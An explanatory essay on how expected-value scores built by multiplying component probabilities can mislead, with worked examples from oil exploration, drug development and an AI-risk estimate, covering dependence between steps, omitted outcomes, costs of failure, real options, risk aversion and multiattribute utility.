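# Expected-value scores built from component probabilities: what they leave out and when it matters

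## How component probabilities become one score

An expected-value score is a single number meant to summarize how promising an uncertain plan is. Someone choosing between plans breaks each one into the steps that must succeed, estimates the probability of each step, multiplies those probabilities together, and multiplies the result by the value of success. Oil companies and drug developers compare projects this way, and people have used similar arithmetic to estimate risks from artificial intelligence. The method is quick and easy to check, but the score leaves out a lot about a plan, and whether that matters depends on how the score is used.

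### Expected value

An action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. Fischhoff and colleagues (1980) describe how to use it to make a decision in *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*. The decision maker lists the feasible actions and every possible consequence of each. They judge how good or bad each consequence would be and how likely it is, multiply the two judgments, and add up the results for each action. They then choose the action with the largest total.

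The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Computing an expected value therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better.

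One way to find those distances is to ask about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff is worth 1, and the traveler would be equally happy with Bangkok or a ticket giving a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every outcome's value never changes which action has the highest expected value, a property the multiplied score lacks.

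### The chain rule

The probabilities in the sum often have to come from smaller pieces. If a plan needs events A, B and C, it succeeds only when all three happen. The conditional probability P(B given A) is the chance of B on the supposition that A has happened, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that definition, and applying it again for C, gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

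*Independence*, Tsun's textbook chapter on probability, illustrates the rule with a shuffled deck of 52 cards. The chance that the top three cards are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order, is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50, or 1 in 132,600. The denominators shrink because each draw removes a card.

When the events are independent, meaning that learning the outcomes of earlier ones doesn't change the chances of later ones, the chain rule reduces to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Otherwise, multiplying the separate chances can give a very inaccurate result. Tsun imagines two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.9. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it three times. Each toss on its own has a 0.6 chance of heads, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.216, but the true chance of three heads is 0.378. A first head makes it more likely that the 0.9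 coin was picked, so the chance of a second head rises to 0.75, and after two heads the chance of a third is 0.84. The chain rule gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.378.

Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent has done harm in court. At Sally Clark's murder trial in England in 1999, a pediatrician took the rate of sudden unexplained infant death in families like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it. He testified that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million. That calculation is valid only if a first death makes a second no more likely, but siblings share genes and a home, so a second death may be more likely. The jury convicted Clark, and she spent three years in prison before her conviction was overturned in 2003 (The Fallacy Files, *The Independence Fallacy*).

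A component probability should therefore be the chance that one necessary part of a plan succeeds, given that the earlier parts have succeeded.

### The multiplied score

Put a value on full success, and the multiplied score follows:

S = p1 × p2 × p3 × V

The p's are the component probabilities and V is the value of full success. Two hypothetical projects each need a working prototype, then a permit, then enough buyers.

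| | Prototype | Permit, given a prototype | Buyers, given both | Chance of full success | Value of full success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 100 | 27 |
| Project B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 140 | 25.2 |

Project A wins narrowly. Project B offers the bigger prize but fails more often.

Whether 27 is really the expected value of Project A is another matter. The project can end in four ways. The prototype fails with probability 0.4. The prototype works but the permit never comes with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The project gets its permit and then finds too few buyers with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03. Full success has the remaining 0.27. Write v1, v2 and v3 for the values of the three failures, and the expected value is

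0.4 × v1 + 0.3 × v2 + 0.03 × v3 + 0.27 × V

The multiplied score is only the final term. It equals the expected value only if V includes everything about success that matters to the decision-maker and the outcomes short of full success either are all worth zero or have gains and losses that happen to cancel out.

The choice of zero on the value scale can also change the ranking. Subtracting 25 from the value of every outcome, including failure, lowers the expected values to 2 for Project A and 0.2 for Project B, which keeps them in the same order. But the usual multiplication, which uses only the value of success, now gives 0.27 × 75 = 20.25 for Project A and 0.18 × 115 = 20.7 for Project B. This puts Project B ahead even though neither project has changed, because the multiplied score leaves out failure, which is now worth −25 instead of 0.

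### Why people use such scores

The simplest reason to multiply component probabilities is that people are bad at estimating the combined probability by intuition. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, asked 215 physicians about outcomes that required two things to happen, such as a baby turning out of an awkward position during labor and then being delivered vaginally. The chance of both can't exceed the chance of either. Yet 78.1% of the physicians broke this rule, typically by rating the whole sequence at least as likely as one of its steps. Only one gave exactly the product of their own two estimates. On average, the physicians' answers exceeded that product by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the survey.

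One of the three surveys asked obstetricians for the probabilities of the two steps first, in the hope that this would lead them to the right arithmetic. Of these obstetricians, 70.3% still made the error, compared with 74.6% of those who gave the overall probability first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So after a question is split into parts, someone still has to multiply the probabilities.

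Writing out the parts also makes the assumptions explicit. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) proposes a forecasting method for AI agents based on this principle. The agent records a starting probability and a separate numerical adjustment for each factor, and a fixed formula combines them. A reader who distrusts the forecast can look for the number that may be wrong. Writing out the parts also helps with comparisons. The table above shows that Project A leads because of the prototype and the permit, and that the two projects don't differ on buyers.

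Estimating each step separately also makes disagreements easier to find. Suppose one colleague gives Project A's three steps chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9, 0.3 and 1. Both arrive at 0.27, so their overall scores alone wouldn't show that they disagree about every step. Oil geologists, who multiply separate chances for the features a prospect needs, make a point of discussing outlying estimates because, according to AAPG Explorer, many reflect either knowledge the others lack or a mistake that discussion can correct.

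*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplied six conditional probabilities to communicate best guesses and make disagreement productive. The first was the chance that powerful AI systems able to plan strategically would become feasible by 2070, and the last was the chance that humanity's permanent loss of power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe. The product (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to above 10% in 2022. Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, with good reason, since low and high estimates for the premises moved the original answer between roughly 1% and 40%.

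### Three faults

A multiplied score can mislead because a probability is wrong, or because the score leaves out an outcome or a dimension of value. Any of these errors can cause the wrong project to rank first, but each needs a different fix.

Any of the p's can be wrong. If Project B's chance of a permit is really 0.45 rather than 0.4, its score should be 28.35, and it beats Project A. Better evidence or better forecasters can fix this kind of error. Overconfidence was the most common error in the research that Fischhoff and colleagues reviewed. Carlsmith points out that when a product has many steps, people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, in which case adding steps lowers the result. Ten steps at 0.9 each give a probability of only 0.35.

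A missing outcome is a possible result that has no term in the sum. Suppose another firm would pay 10 for Project B's prototype if the permit never came. This has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it adds 3 to Project B's expected value, raising it to 28.2, above Project A's. Refining the three component probabilities would not have revealed this. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar gap in his own estimate. The kind of catastrophe he considers could happen even if some of his six premises were false, so their product is a lower bound. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that assessing overall risk also requires examining the alternative routes. Such gaps are easy to overlook. Fischhoff and colleagues report that people have trouble listing all the options and consequences,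 and that they don't seem very sensitive to omissions in other people's lists.

A dimension of value is one respect in which outcomes can be better or worse, such as money, health or privacy. If the values omit a dimension the decision maker cares about, the score can be wrong even when every probability is right and every outcome is listed, and more accurate forecasting won't correct it. Suppose that Project A, if it succeeds, will expose its customers' medical records, and that V counts only money. If the decision maker would give up 10 to prevent the exposure, success is worth 90, not 100. Project A's score then drops to 24.3, and Project B should be chosen instead.

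Careful modeling of uncertainty doesn't guard against this fault either. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) notes that analysts who use decision trees to plan a series of choices under uncertainty generally pay little attention to how they appraise outcomes. They often just look for the highest profit or the lowest cost.

A score can miss both an outcome and a dimension of the same event. If the medical records leak and customers sue, the legal bill is a monetary outcome the analyst forgot. The customers' loss of privacy is a different kind of harm, and an analyst could give it no weight even after listing the leak and estimating the lawsuit's cost correctly.

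### Ranking and threshold decisions

How much an error matters depends on the decision. In a ranking decision, someone picks the best of several options, so only the order of the scores matters. A threshold decision is about whether one option is good enough to go ahead. The economist Herbert Simon called the search for a good-enough option "satisficing". Such a search stops at the first acceptable option, which may be worse than others that nobody examined.

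Product developers use multiplied probabilities to decide whether a project passes a threshold. In *TVP*, a catalog of innovation metrics, Fusfeld describes multiplying a project's chance of technical success by its chance of commercial success, and suggests probability of success as a key criterion for advancing a project to its next stage. Other procedures combine thresholds with ranking. Under the UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, officials discard options that fail critical standards and then, if no remaining option dominates the others, rank those that are left.

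An error that affects both projects can change whether either is worth doing without changing which ranks higher. Suppose each project has an uncounted overhead of 30. Project A is then worth −3 and Project B −4.8, so A still ranks higher, but neither is worth doing. Suppose instead that the chance of finding buyers is 0.6 for both projects, not 0.9. The scores fall to 18 and 16.8, which leaves the order unchanged, but a firm that requires at least 20 should now turn both down.

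An error confined to one option can instead change the ranking without changing which options pass a fixed threshold. Correcting Project B's chance of a permit from 0.4 to 0.45 reversed the ranking, but both projects pass a threshold of 20 before and after the correction.

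## What the score can miss when only money counts

A multiplied score can mislead even a firm that cares only about money. Oil companies and drug developers have both had to go beyond simple multiplication, because wells and clinical trials cost money whether or not they succeed, and components that look separate often depend on the same facts.

### How oil companies score a prospect

A prospect is a place where a company thinks it might find oil or gas. For oil to be there, a source rock rich in organic matter must have generated it, a porous reservoir rock must hold it, the layers must form a trap where it can collect, and a seal of impermeable rock must stop it from leaking upward. Geologists estimate the chance that each requirement is met and multiply these chances to get the chance of geological success, or Pg.

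*Notes on petroleum industry standard geological probability assessments* (Szilágyi, 2012) describes two standard lists of components. One has five components and gives the oil's migration from source to trap a separate probability. The other has four because it combines migration with the seal. In both, a component gets a 1 if the evidence proves it, a 0 if the evidence rules it out, and about 0.5 if there is no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced.

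The company then works out what the well is worth. Peel (2016), in *Prospect risk, pot odds, and efficient drill or no-drill decision making*, gives the usual formula:

Expected value = Pg × reward of success − (1 − Pg) × cost of failure

In one of Peel's examples, a failed well costs $100 million, a discovery is worth $1 billion, and Pg is 0.2. The multiplied score is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. But the well also has a 0.8 chance of losing $100 million, so the expected value is $120 million. If a failed well cost $300 million instead, the multiplied score would still be $200 million, but the expected value would be −$40 million.

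### How drug developers score a candidate

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests whether it is safe, Phase 2 whether it works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 whether it works in larger groups of patients and against existing treatments. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, set out the standard valuation formula, called risk-adjusted net present value. With three phases it is

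rNPV = p1 × p2 × p3 × r − (c1 + p1 × c2 + p1 × p2 × c3)

Each p is the chance of getting through a phase, each c is the cost of a phase, and r is the reward after approval. All amounts are discounted to the present, so a dollar received in ten years counts for less than one received now.

The first term is the multiplied score, and the terms in brackets are the expected cost of development. The developer always pays for Phase 1, but pays for Phase 2 only if the drug passes Phase 1, and for Phase 3 only if it passes the first two. Suppose the phases cost 10, 30 and 100, the chances of passing are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and approval is worth 1,000. The expected reward is 144 and the expected cost is 10 + 18 + 24 = 52, so the drug is worth 92. Someone who subtracted the full cost of all three phases would value it at only 4, because they would count the full cost of trials that may never happen.

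### Multiplied rates and traced rates

Developers often take the component probabilities from the industry's past record. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used 406,038 database entries on trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. They traced each drug's path for each disease and found that 13.8% of the industry's programs went from Phase 1 to approval. When they instead estimated a success rate for each phase and multiplied the rates, as earlier studies had done, they got 6.9%.

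This gap comes from missing records, not from the chain rule. Wong and colleagues point out that the two methods would give the same answer if the records were complete. But a database may list a drug's Phase 1 and Phase 3 trials and nothing in between. The drug must have passed Phase 2, or skipped it because its early results were very good, so the tracing method counts a Phase 2 success. The older method doesn't, so its Phase 2 success rate comes out too low.

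An error of this size can easily change a decision about whether to go ahead. A drug worth 1,000 on approval has an expected reward of 138 at the traced rate of 13.8% and 69 at the multiplied rate of 6.9%. A firm that expects to spend 100 on trials would go ahead based on the first figure but not the second.

Multiplying can also give too high a figure. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) gives the traced rates for the three phases as 66.4%, 48.6% and 59.0%. (Some copies of the original paper have a different Phase 2 figure. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Corrigendum*, attribute this kind of error to a spreadsheet problem.) The three rates multiply to 19.0%, but only 13.8% of programs reached approval. The gap is proportionally larger for cancer drugs. *What Are the Chances of Getting a Cancer Drug Approved?*, by Wong, Siah and Lo, gives phase rates of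 65.0%, 38.0% and 24.1% for 2000 to 2018. These multiply to 6.0%, but only 3.3% of programs reached approval. Wong, Siah and Lo warn against multiplying the rates, because the phases don't combine that way given how they treated missing trial results.

These errors don't necessarily cancel out when a firm ranks projects. An earlier study put the chance of approval at 5.1% for cancer drugs and 9.6% for all drugs, so a cancer drug looked about half as likely to succeed as the average drug. Wong and colleagues put the figures at 3.4% and 13.8%, which made it look a quarter as likely.

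Filling in missing trials doesn't settle the matter either. Kimmitt and Vieira review a 2020 study that also counted missing phases as successes, yet its rates for the early 2010s multiply to only about 2%. Another study they review, covering 1989 to 2002, found an overall rate of 26.4%. The studies differ in their years, companies and definitions. IQVIA (2026), a company that analyzes drug-industry data, reported that success rates across the industry were holding steady. A developer who wants a rate for a new drug still has to decide which past drugs it resembles.

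### Components that share a cause

Even with perfect records, the separate chances of two components don't determine the chance of getting both. If each has a chance of 0.5, the chance of both can be anything from 0, when they never occur together, to 0.5, when they always do. It is 0.25 only if they are independent. In general, the chance of both is at most the smaller of the two chances and at least their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative.

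Geologists run into this when the same rock is both the source of the oil and the seal above it. Szilágyi gives the example of a layer of marl, a clay-rich limestone. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the marl is present, and that if present it is certain to work as both source and seal. The chance of having both is then 0.6, but a geologist who enters 0.6 for each in the standard list and multiplies them will get 0.36.

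One line on the standard list can also cover more than one independent event. The list has a single line for the trap, but forming the trap may have required two separate episodes of folding, tens of millions of years apart. The geologist should then estimate a chance for each episode and multiply them. Szilágyi therefore recommends starting from the prospect's geological history, listing the independent events that must have happened, and multiplying their probabilities.

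Within a single component, the industry often uses a "weak link" rule, which takes the lowest of the chances. If the source rock has a 0.8 chance of being plentiful enough, a 0.6 chance of producing the right kind of fluid and a 0.9 chance of having been heated enough, the rule gives 0.6. Multiplying would give 0.43. Szilágyi notes that the rule has no mathematical justification. The joint chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, so taking 0.6 in effect assumes the strongest possible dependence.

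Szilágyi thinks independence is a reasonable assumption for most prospects, and according to AAPG Explorer, it usually isn't a problem when a well has a single target. But many wells have several targets. *Geologic and Economic Risk Factors in OCS Lease Sale Evaluations* (Lore, 2000) describes how the US Minerals Management Service assessed prospects in the Gulf of Mexico, most of which had more than one trap or oil-bearing layer. Neighboring traps may share a seal, a reservoir rock or a route by which the oil arrived. Lore calls the assumption of independence "nearly always inappropriate" for such prospects.

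Here the assumption makes a prospect look too good. Suppose it has two traps, each with a 0.3 chance of holding oil. If the traps are independent, the chance that at least one holds oil is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If they stand or fall together, it is 0.3. The agency chose a point between the two extremes:

P = y × (P if independent − P if fully dependent) + P if fully dependent

The fraction y represents how independent the analysts think the traps are. With y at 0.5, the chance is 0.405. Choosing y still takes judgment, but including it in the formula lets colleagues see the assumption and dispute it.

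### The multiple-stage objection

Critics of multiplying many probabilities have a more general complaint, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages it must pass through and giving each a moderate-sounding chance, because the product will be tiny.

Under the oil industry's convention for missing evidence, a geologist who knows nothing about any component should enter about 0.5 for each. That gives a Pg of about 3% on the five-component list and about 6% on the four-component list. The ground and the geologist's knowledge of it are the same in both cases. The estimates differ only because the five-component list splits the requirements more finely.

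Supporters of the method reply that using conditional probabilities, as in the chain rule, avoids the problem however many stages there are. For example, suppose a job applicant faces six rounds of interviews and would have a 0.5 chance of passing any one of them on its own. Multiplying six 0.5s gives under 2%. But an applicant who passes the first round is probably a strong one, and so more likely to pass the later rounds. If the conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 20%.

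The reply is right about the mathematics, but whether it makes the estimates sound depends on whether people actually think conditionally, which takes some effort. Someone estimating a drug's chances in Phase 3 has to picture a drug that has already done well in Phase 2, which isn't the typical drug that entered Phase 1. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* models this selection explicitly, using simulations to calculate the chance of success in a later phase from the drugs that earlier decisions have let through, where a traditional model would start from a fixed rate. Conditional thinking also doesn't correct for people's reluctance to call a step nearly certain, a problem Carlsmith raised about his own estimate.

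But people who don't multiply make errors too. The physicians whom Arkes and colleagues surveyed usually put the chance of a two-step outcome above the product of their own estimates for the two steps. So splitting an outcome into many stages may correct an estimate that was too optimistic, but it may also make a pessimistic one worse.

An estimator can check which is happening by merging two neighboring stages, estimating the merged stage from scratch, and seeing whether the overall answer changes. AAPG Explorer suggests estimating each factor's chance of failure as well as its chance of success, and keeping a record of estimates to compare with what the wells find. If a company's prospects with a Pg of 0.1 strike oil a quarter of the time, its geologists are multiplying too many cautious numbers.

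### Costs of failure and partial success

Project A leads Project B by 27 to 25.2 when failure is counted as worth nothing. Suppose that if B fails, its developers will have learned something worth 5 to them. B fails with probability 0.82, so its expected value becomes 25.2 + 0.82 × 5 = 29.3, and B is now the better choice.

That holds only if a failure of A would be less informative. If either failure is worth 5, A also gains 0.73 × 5 and reaches 30.65, so it still scores higher than B. B fails more often, so it gains slightly more than A when both failures have the same value, but that value would have to exceed 20 for B to score higher.

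How much an omitted outcome matters also depends on how likely it is. Project B scores 1.8 less than A. An omitted outcome that occurs whenever B fails would close that gap if it were worth only about 2.2. Suppose instead that the omitted outcome is a partial success, in which B gets its prototype and permit but finds too few buyers for the full product and sells a smaller version. The probability of this is only 0.02, so the smaller version would have to be worth 90. This suggests looking first for omitted outcomes that follow early failures, since those failures are usually the common ones. A rare outcome is worth looking for only if the sums involved are large, as in a major accident.

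Oil companies deal with partial success by distinguishing a discovery from a profitable discovery. A well may find too little oil to justify developing the field. Lore explains that analysts at the Minerals Management Service first estimated the chance of geological success (Pg), then simulated the finances of a discovery many times. If Pg is 0.3 and a third of the simulated discoveries lose money, the chance of economic success is 0.2. Multiplying 0.3 by the value of a good discovery would overstate the prospect's worth, because the 0.3 includes discoveries that nobody would develop.

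In drug development, a partial success can be a result that suggests another use for the drug. *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes a kidney cancer drug that does well in Phase 2 by reducing the blood supply to tumors. The developers realize it might also work on lung and breast tumors, so they start a second Phase 2 trial for lung cancer while taking the kidney cancer program into Phase 3. A valuation that allows only for success or failure against kidney cancer would leave out the lung cancer program.

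### The order of tests

The order of a project's stages doesn't change the product of their probabilities, but it can change the expected cost. Suppose a project must pass two tests that cost 10 each, and its chances of passing them are 0.9 and 0.3 whichever comes first. The chance of passing both is 0.27 in either order. If the developers run the harder test first, they pay 10 for it and have a 0.3 chance of needing to pay for the other, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13. If they run the easier test first, the expected cost is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. With a prize of 100 for passing both, the project is worth 27 − 13 = 14 if the harder test comes first and 27 − 19 = 8 if the easier one does.

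When tests differ in cost, the developers should divide each test's cost by its chance of failure and run the test with the lowest result first. The result is 10 / 0.7, or about 14, for the harder test and 10 / 0.1, or 100, for the easier one. The harder test should therefore go first unless it costs more than 70. Drug developers can't reorder their trials freely, since regulators require evidence of safety before large numbers of people take a drug. But the usual order still puts the most expensive phase last, after most of the weak candidates have been dropped.

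### When information is worth having

An early test is valuable because it can stop the developers from spending money on something that will fail, but on average it doesn't improve the project's chances. If a prospect has a Pg of 0.35 and a perfect survey will show whether oil is there, Pg has a 35% chance of rising to 1 and a 65% chance of falling to 0, so the average is still 0.35. Peel and Brooks, in *What to expect when you are prospecting*, compare the survey to an ultrasound scan, which can tell parents whether they are having a girl but can't make a girl more likely. They say that the belief that surveys improve a prospect's chances is common in the oil industry, to the point that managers may set teams a target of raising Pg from 0.2 to 0.3.

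The survey can change the decision. In another of Peel's examples, a failed well costs $100 million, a discovery is worth $250 million, and Pg is 0.4. Drilling has an expected value of $40 million. With a perfect survey, the company would drill only when there was oil, and its expected value before paying for the survey would be 0.4 × $250 million, or $100 million. The survey would be worth up to $60 million, all of it from avoiding failed wells.

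A less informative survey could be worth nothing. Peel borrows a calculation from professional poker players, who work out how likely they would have to be to win in order to break even:

Break-even chance = cost of failure / (reward of success + cost of failure)

For this well, the threshold is 100 / 350, or about 0.29. The geologists think that more work might move their estimate down to 0.35 or up to 0.45. Both are above 0.29, so the company would drill either way and doesn't need to pay for that work. For a threshold decision like this, it only needs to be confident enough about which side of the threshold Pg is on.

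### Later choices

People can change their plans as they learn more, and this freedom has value. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business decision later. It is analogous to a financial option to buy a share at a set price. WIPO lists options to delay a project, expand or shrink it, abandon or sell it, fund it in stages, or switch it to a different use.

WIPO gives the example of a planned factory worth $50 million, whose owners could expand it two years later for $15 million if sales were strong. Suppose that strong and weak sales are equally likely, and that the expansion would bring in another $30 million if sales were strong and nothing if they were weak. If we ignore the discount for later money, committing to the expansion now would add 0.5 × $30 million − $15 million = $0. Waiting would add 0.5 × ($30 million − $15 million) = $7.5 million, because the owners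 would expand only if sales were strong. The factory with the option is therefore worth $57.5 million.

To value a series of such choices, analysts draw a tree of the ways the project could develop and work backward from the end. At each point they assume the managers will take the best available option. If continuing would lose money, the managers can abandon the project, so the rest of that branch is worth zero instead of a negative amount. The risk-adjusted formula for drugs already includes a simple version of this, since a developer whose drug fails a phase doesn't pay for the next one. But it leaves out the choice to drop a drug that passed its trials if a competitor has since taken the market, or to follow up an unexpected result.

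Valuing options can also make a bad project look good. Greater uncertainty usually raises an option's value, because the holder can take advantage of good outcomes and walk away from bad ones. WIPO warns firms not to assume that a market is highly unpredictable just because they know little about it. The standard formulas for financial options may not apply, because they assume that traders can assemble a set of investments that behaves just like the option, which is rarely possible for an experimental drug. And an option is worth its calculated value only if managers will abandon a losing project.

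### How informative a trial is

Mellnik and Scannell argue that a deeper problem with the standard drug valuation is that it ignores how well the trials distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones. They imagine two drugs in Phase 2 trials of the same cost and length. The first trial uses a measure on which many patients improve even with a placebo. The second uses a biological marker that follows the disease closely and shows no placebo effect. If both drugs have the same chance of going on to Phase 3, the formula treats the trials alike, even though passing the second is much better evidence that a drug works.

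Two tests that a drug candidate is equally likely to pass can differ in value. Suppose half of a company's candidates work, and it can use either a test that is no better than a coin toss or a perfect one. A candidate has a 0.5 chance of passing either, but only half of those that pass the coin toss work, compared with all of those that pass the perfect test. If the next trial costs 50, always detects whether a drug works, and leads to a reward of 100 for one that does, then continuing with a candidate that passed is worth 0.5 × 100 − 50 = 0 after the coin toss and 100 − 50 = 50 after the perfect test.

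Mellnik and Scannell modeled four stages of drug testing, with pass rates similar to the industry's. A candidate starts with about a 5% chance of earning a positive return, which rises to 38% if it passes all four stages. They then made the tests uninformative about a candidate's real prospects and changed nothing else. Candidates still had about an 8% chance of passing all four stages, but those that passed were no more likely to earn a positive return than before testing.

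Mellnik and Scannell accept that a developer could enter a higher chance of success in Phase 3 after a more informative Phase 2, but they point out that the standard formula provides no way to calculate how much higher. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to developers who use industry averages for the p's. If each p reflected the quality of the preceding trial, and r reflected how well an approved drug was likely to sell, the formula would give the right answer, but most of the work would go into finding those numbers.

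The same point applies to success rates. IQVIA reports that in the latest three-year period, 75% of the AI-enabled programs at small biotechnology companies succeeded in Phase 1. The companies may have picked better drugs, or their trials may have let more weak ones through. Results from Phases 2 and 3 will help show which.

### Equal expected values, unequal risks

An expected value is an average, so very different gambles can have the same one. Peel compares three prospects that each have an expected value of $40 million and a break-even chance of 0.167 but differ in cost, reward and chance of success. The hypothetical prospects below fit that description, with amounts in millions of dollars.

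| | Chance of success | Reward of success | Cost of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect X | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Prospect Y | 0.25 | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Prospect Z | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 40 |

A company with $150 million has an 80% chance of going bankrupt if it drills Prospect X. It can survive one failure at Prospect Y, and it could afford seven dry wells like Prospect Z. Prospect X is also the most sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of success. If its chance is really 0.15, it loses money on average, whereas Prospect Z would still be well worth drilling with a chance of 0.45.

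A richer company might avoid Prospect X too. Suppose a company has $250 million and its owners value each doubling of their wealth equally. They are risk averse, meaning they would accept a guaranteed sum smaller than a gamble's average payoff instead of the gamble. Drilling Prospect X would leave them with either $1,250 million or $50 million, which, given the odds, is only as good to them as having $95 million for certain. Drilling Prospect Y is as good as having $238 million for certain, and drilling Prospect Z is as good as having $284 million. Only Prospect Z is better than keeping their $250 million, so they should drill it and not the other two, although all three have the same expected value in money.

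In this case every probability is right and every outcome is on the list. The mistake is to treat a dollar as worth the same to someone who is nearly ruined as to someone who is rich. Decision makers can correct this by using values that reflect their own attitude to risk, which they can find by considering hypothetical gambles, as with the traveler choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, or they can look at the whole range of outcomes. Mellnik and Scannell recommend looking at the range for drugs because a single figure doesn't show the risk. They add that simulations have trouble with rare events such as a blockbuster drug, which are often what investors care about most.

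A large company has less reason to worry about any one project. If it drills many wells with positive expected values, its gains should outweigh its losses, provided it can survive a bad run. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* applies similar reasoning to drug programs that each aim at a different biological target. If each program has a 0.02 chance of success and they are all independent, the chance that all N fail is 0.98^N, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes 114 programs. But programs for the same disease may rely on the same theory of its cause. In the extreme case where all 114 succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is only 2%.

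## Dimensions of value the score has no place for

Adjusting a score for risk or for later choices still leaves money as the only thing that counts. Suppose a company can develop only one of two drugs. Each has a 0.2 chance of approval and would then earn $500 million, so each has expected earnings of $100 million. Their trials cost the same, so a score based on money ranks them equal. But Drug M, once on the market, would give patients a total of 1,000 extra years of healthy life, and Drug N would give them 10,000. Multiplying by 0.2 gives expected benefits of 200 and 2,000 years. If the company would give up w million dollars for each healthy year, the drugs are worth

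Drug M: 100 + 200 × w

Drug N: 100 + 2,000 × w

Drug N is better if w is above zero. Leaving health out of the score is equivalent to setting w to zero, even if nobody at the company believes it is zero. If Drug N's expected earnings were $99 million, the money-only score would favor Drug M, and the company would give up 1,800 expected years of healthy life for $1 million, or about $556 per healthy year.

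A score usually doesn't need a separate term for something it already counts. In *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, Abbas (2010) gives the example of a house buyer who would count maintenance twice by adding it to the total cost of the house, unless the buyer also takes pride in owning a house that needs little of it. Similarly, if doctors prefer the better drug, the earnings forecast already includes some of the benefit to patients, but only as a source of income. A company that also cares about patients for their own sake needs another term.

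### Putting several dimensions on one scale

The standard method for doing this is multiattribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Companies can use it for goals other than profit. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), Keeney assessed a ten-dimensional utility function for members of a consulting firm.

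In this method, the decision maker values outcomes with the same kind of gamble as in the traveler's choice between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Here the outcome that is best on every dimension has a utility of 1, and the one that is worst on every dimension has a utility of 0. With a handful of outcomes, the decision maker can consider a gamble for each one. But five dimensions with ten levels each make 100,000 possible outcomes, so analysts look for a shortcut.

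The shortcut is to assess each dimension separately and then combine the results, which works only if the decision maker's preferences meet certain conditions. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines two:

- Two dimensions are preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-offs between them don't depend on the levels of the other dimensions. For example, the earnings that a company would give up for a healthy year shouldn't depend on how well it protects patients' privacy.
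- A dimension is utility independent of the rest if preferences between gambles on it don't depend on the levels of the others. A company that prefers a safe $50 million to an even chance of $120 million should do so whether its drug helps many patients or few.

With two dimensions, each must be utility independent of the other. With three or more, it is enough that one dimension is utility independent of all the others and that every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function must then take one of two forms. The additive form is

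U = k1 × u1 + k2 × u2 + … + kn × un

and the multiplicative form is

1 + k × U = (1 + k × k1 × u1) × (1 + k × k2 × u2) × … × (1 + k × kn × un)

Each u is the utility of the result on one dimension, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each numbered k is the utility of an outcome that is best on the dimension with the same number and worst on all the others. The unnumbered k is a constant, greater than −1 and not zero, that makes U equal 1 when every u is 1.

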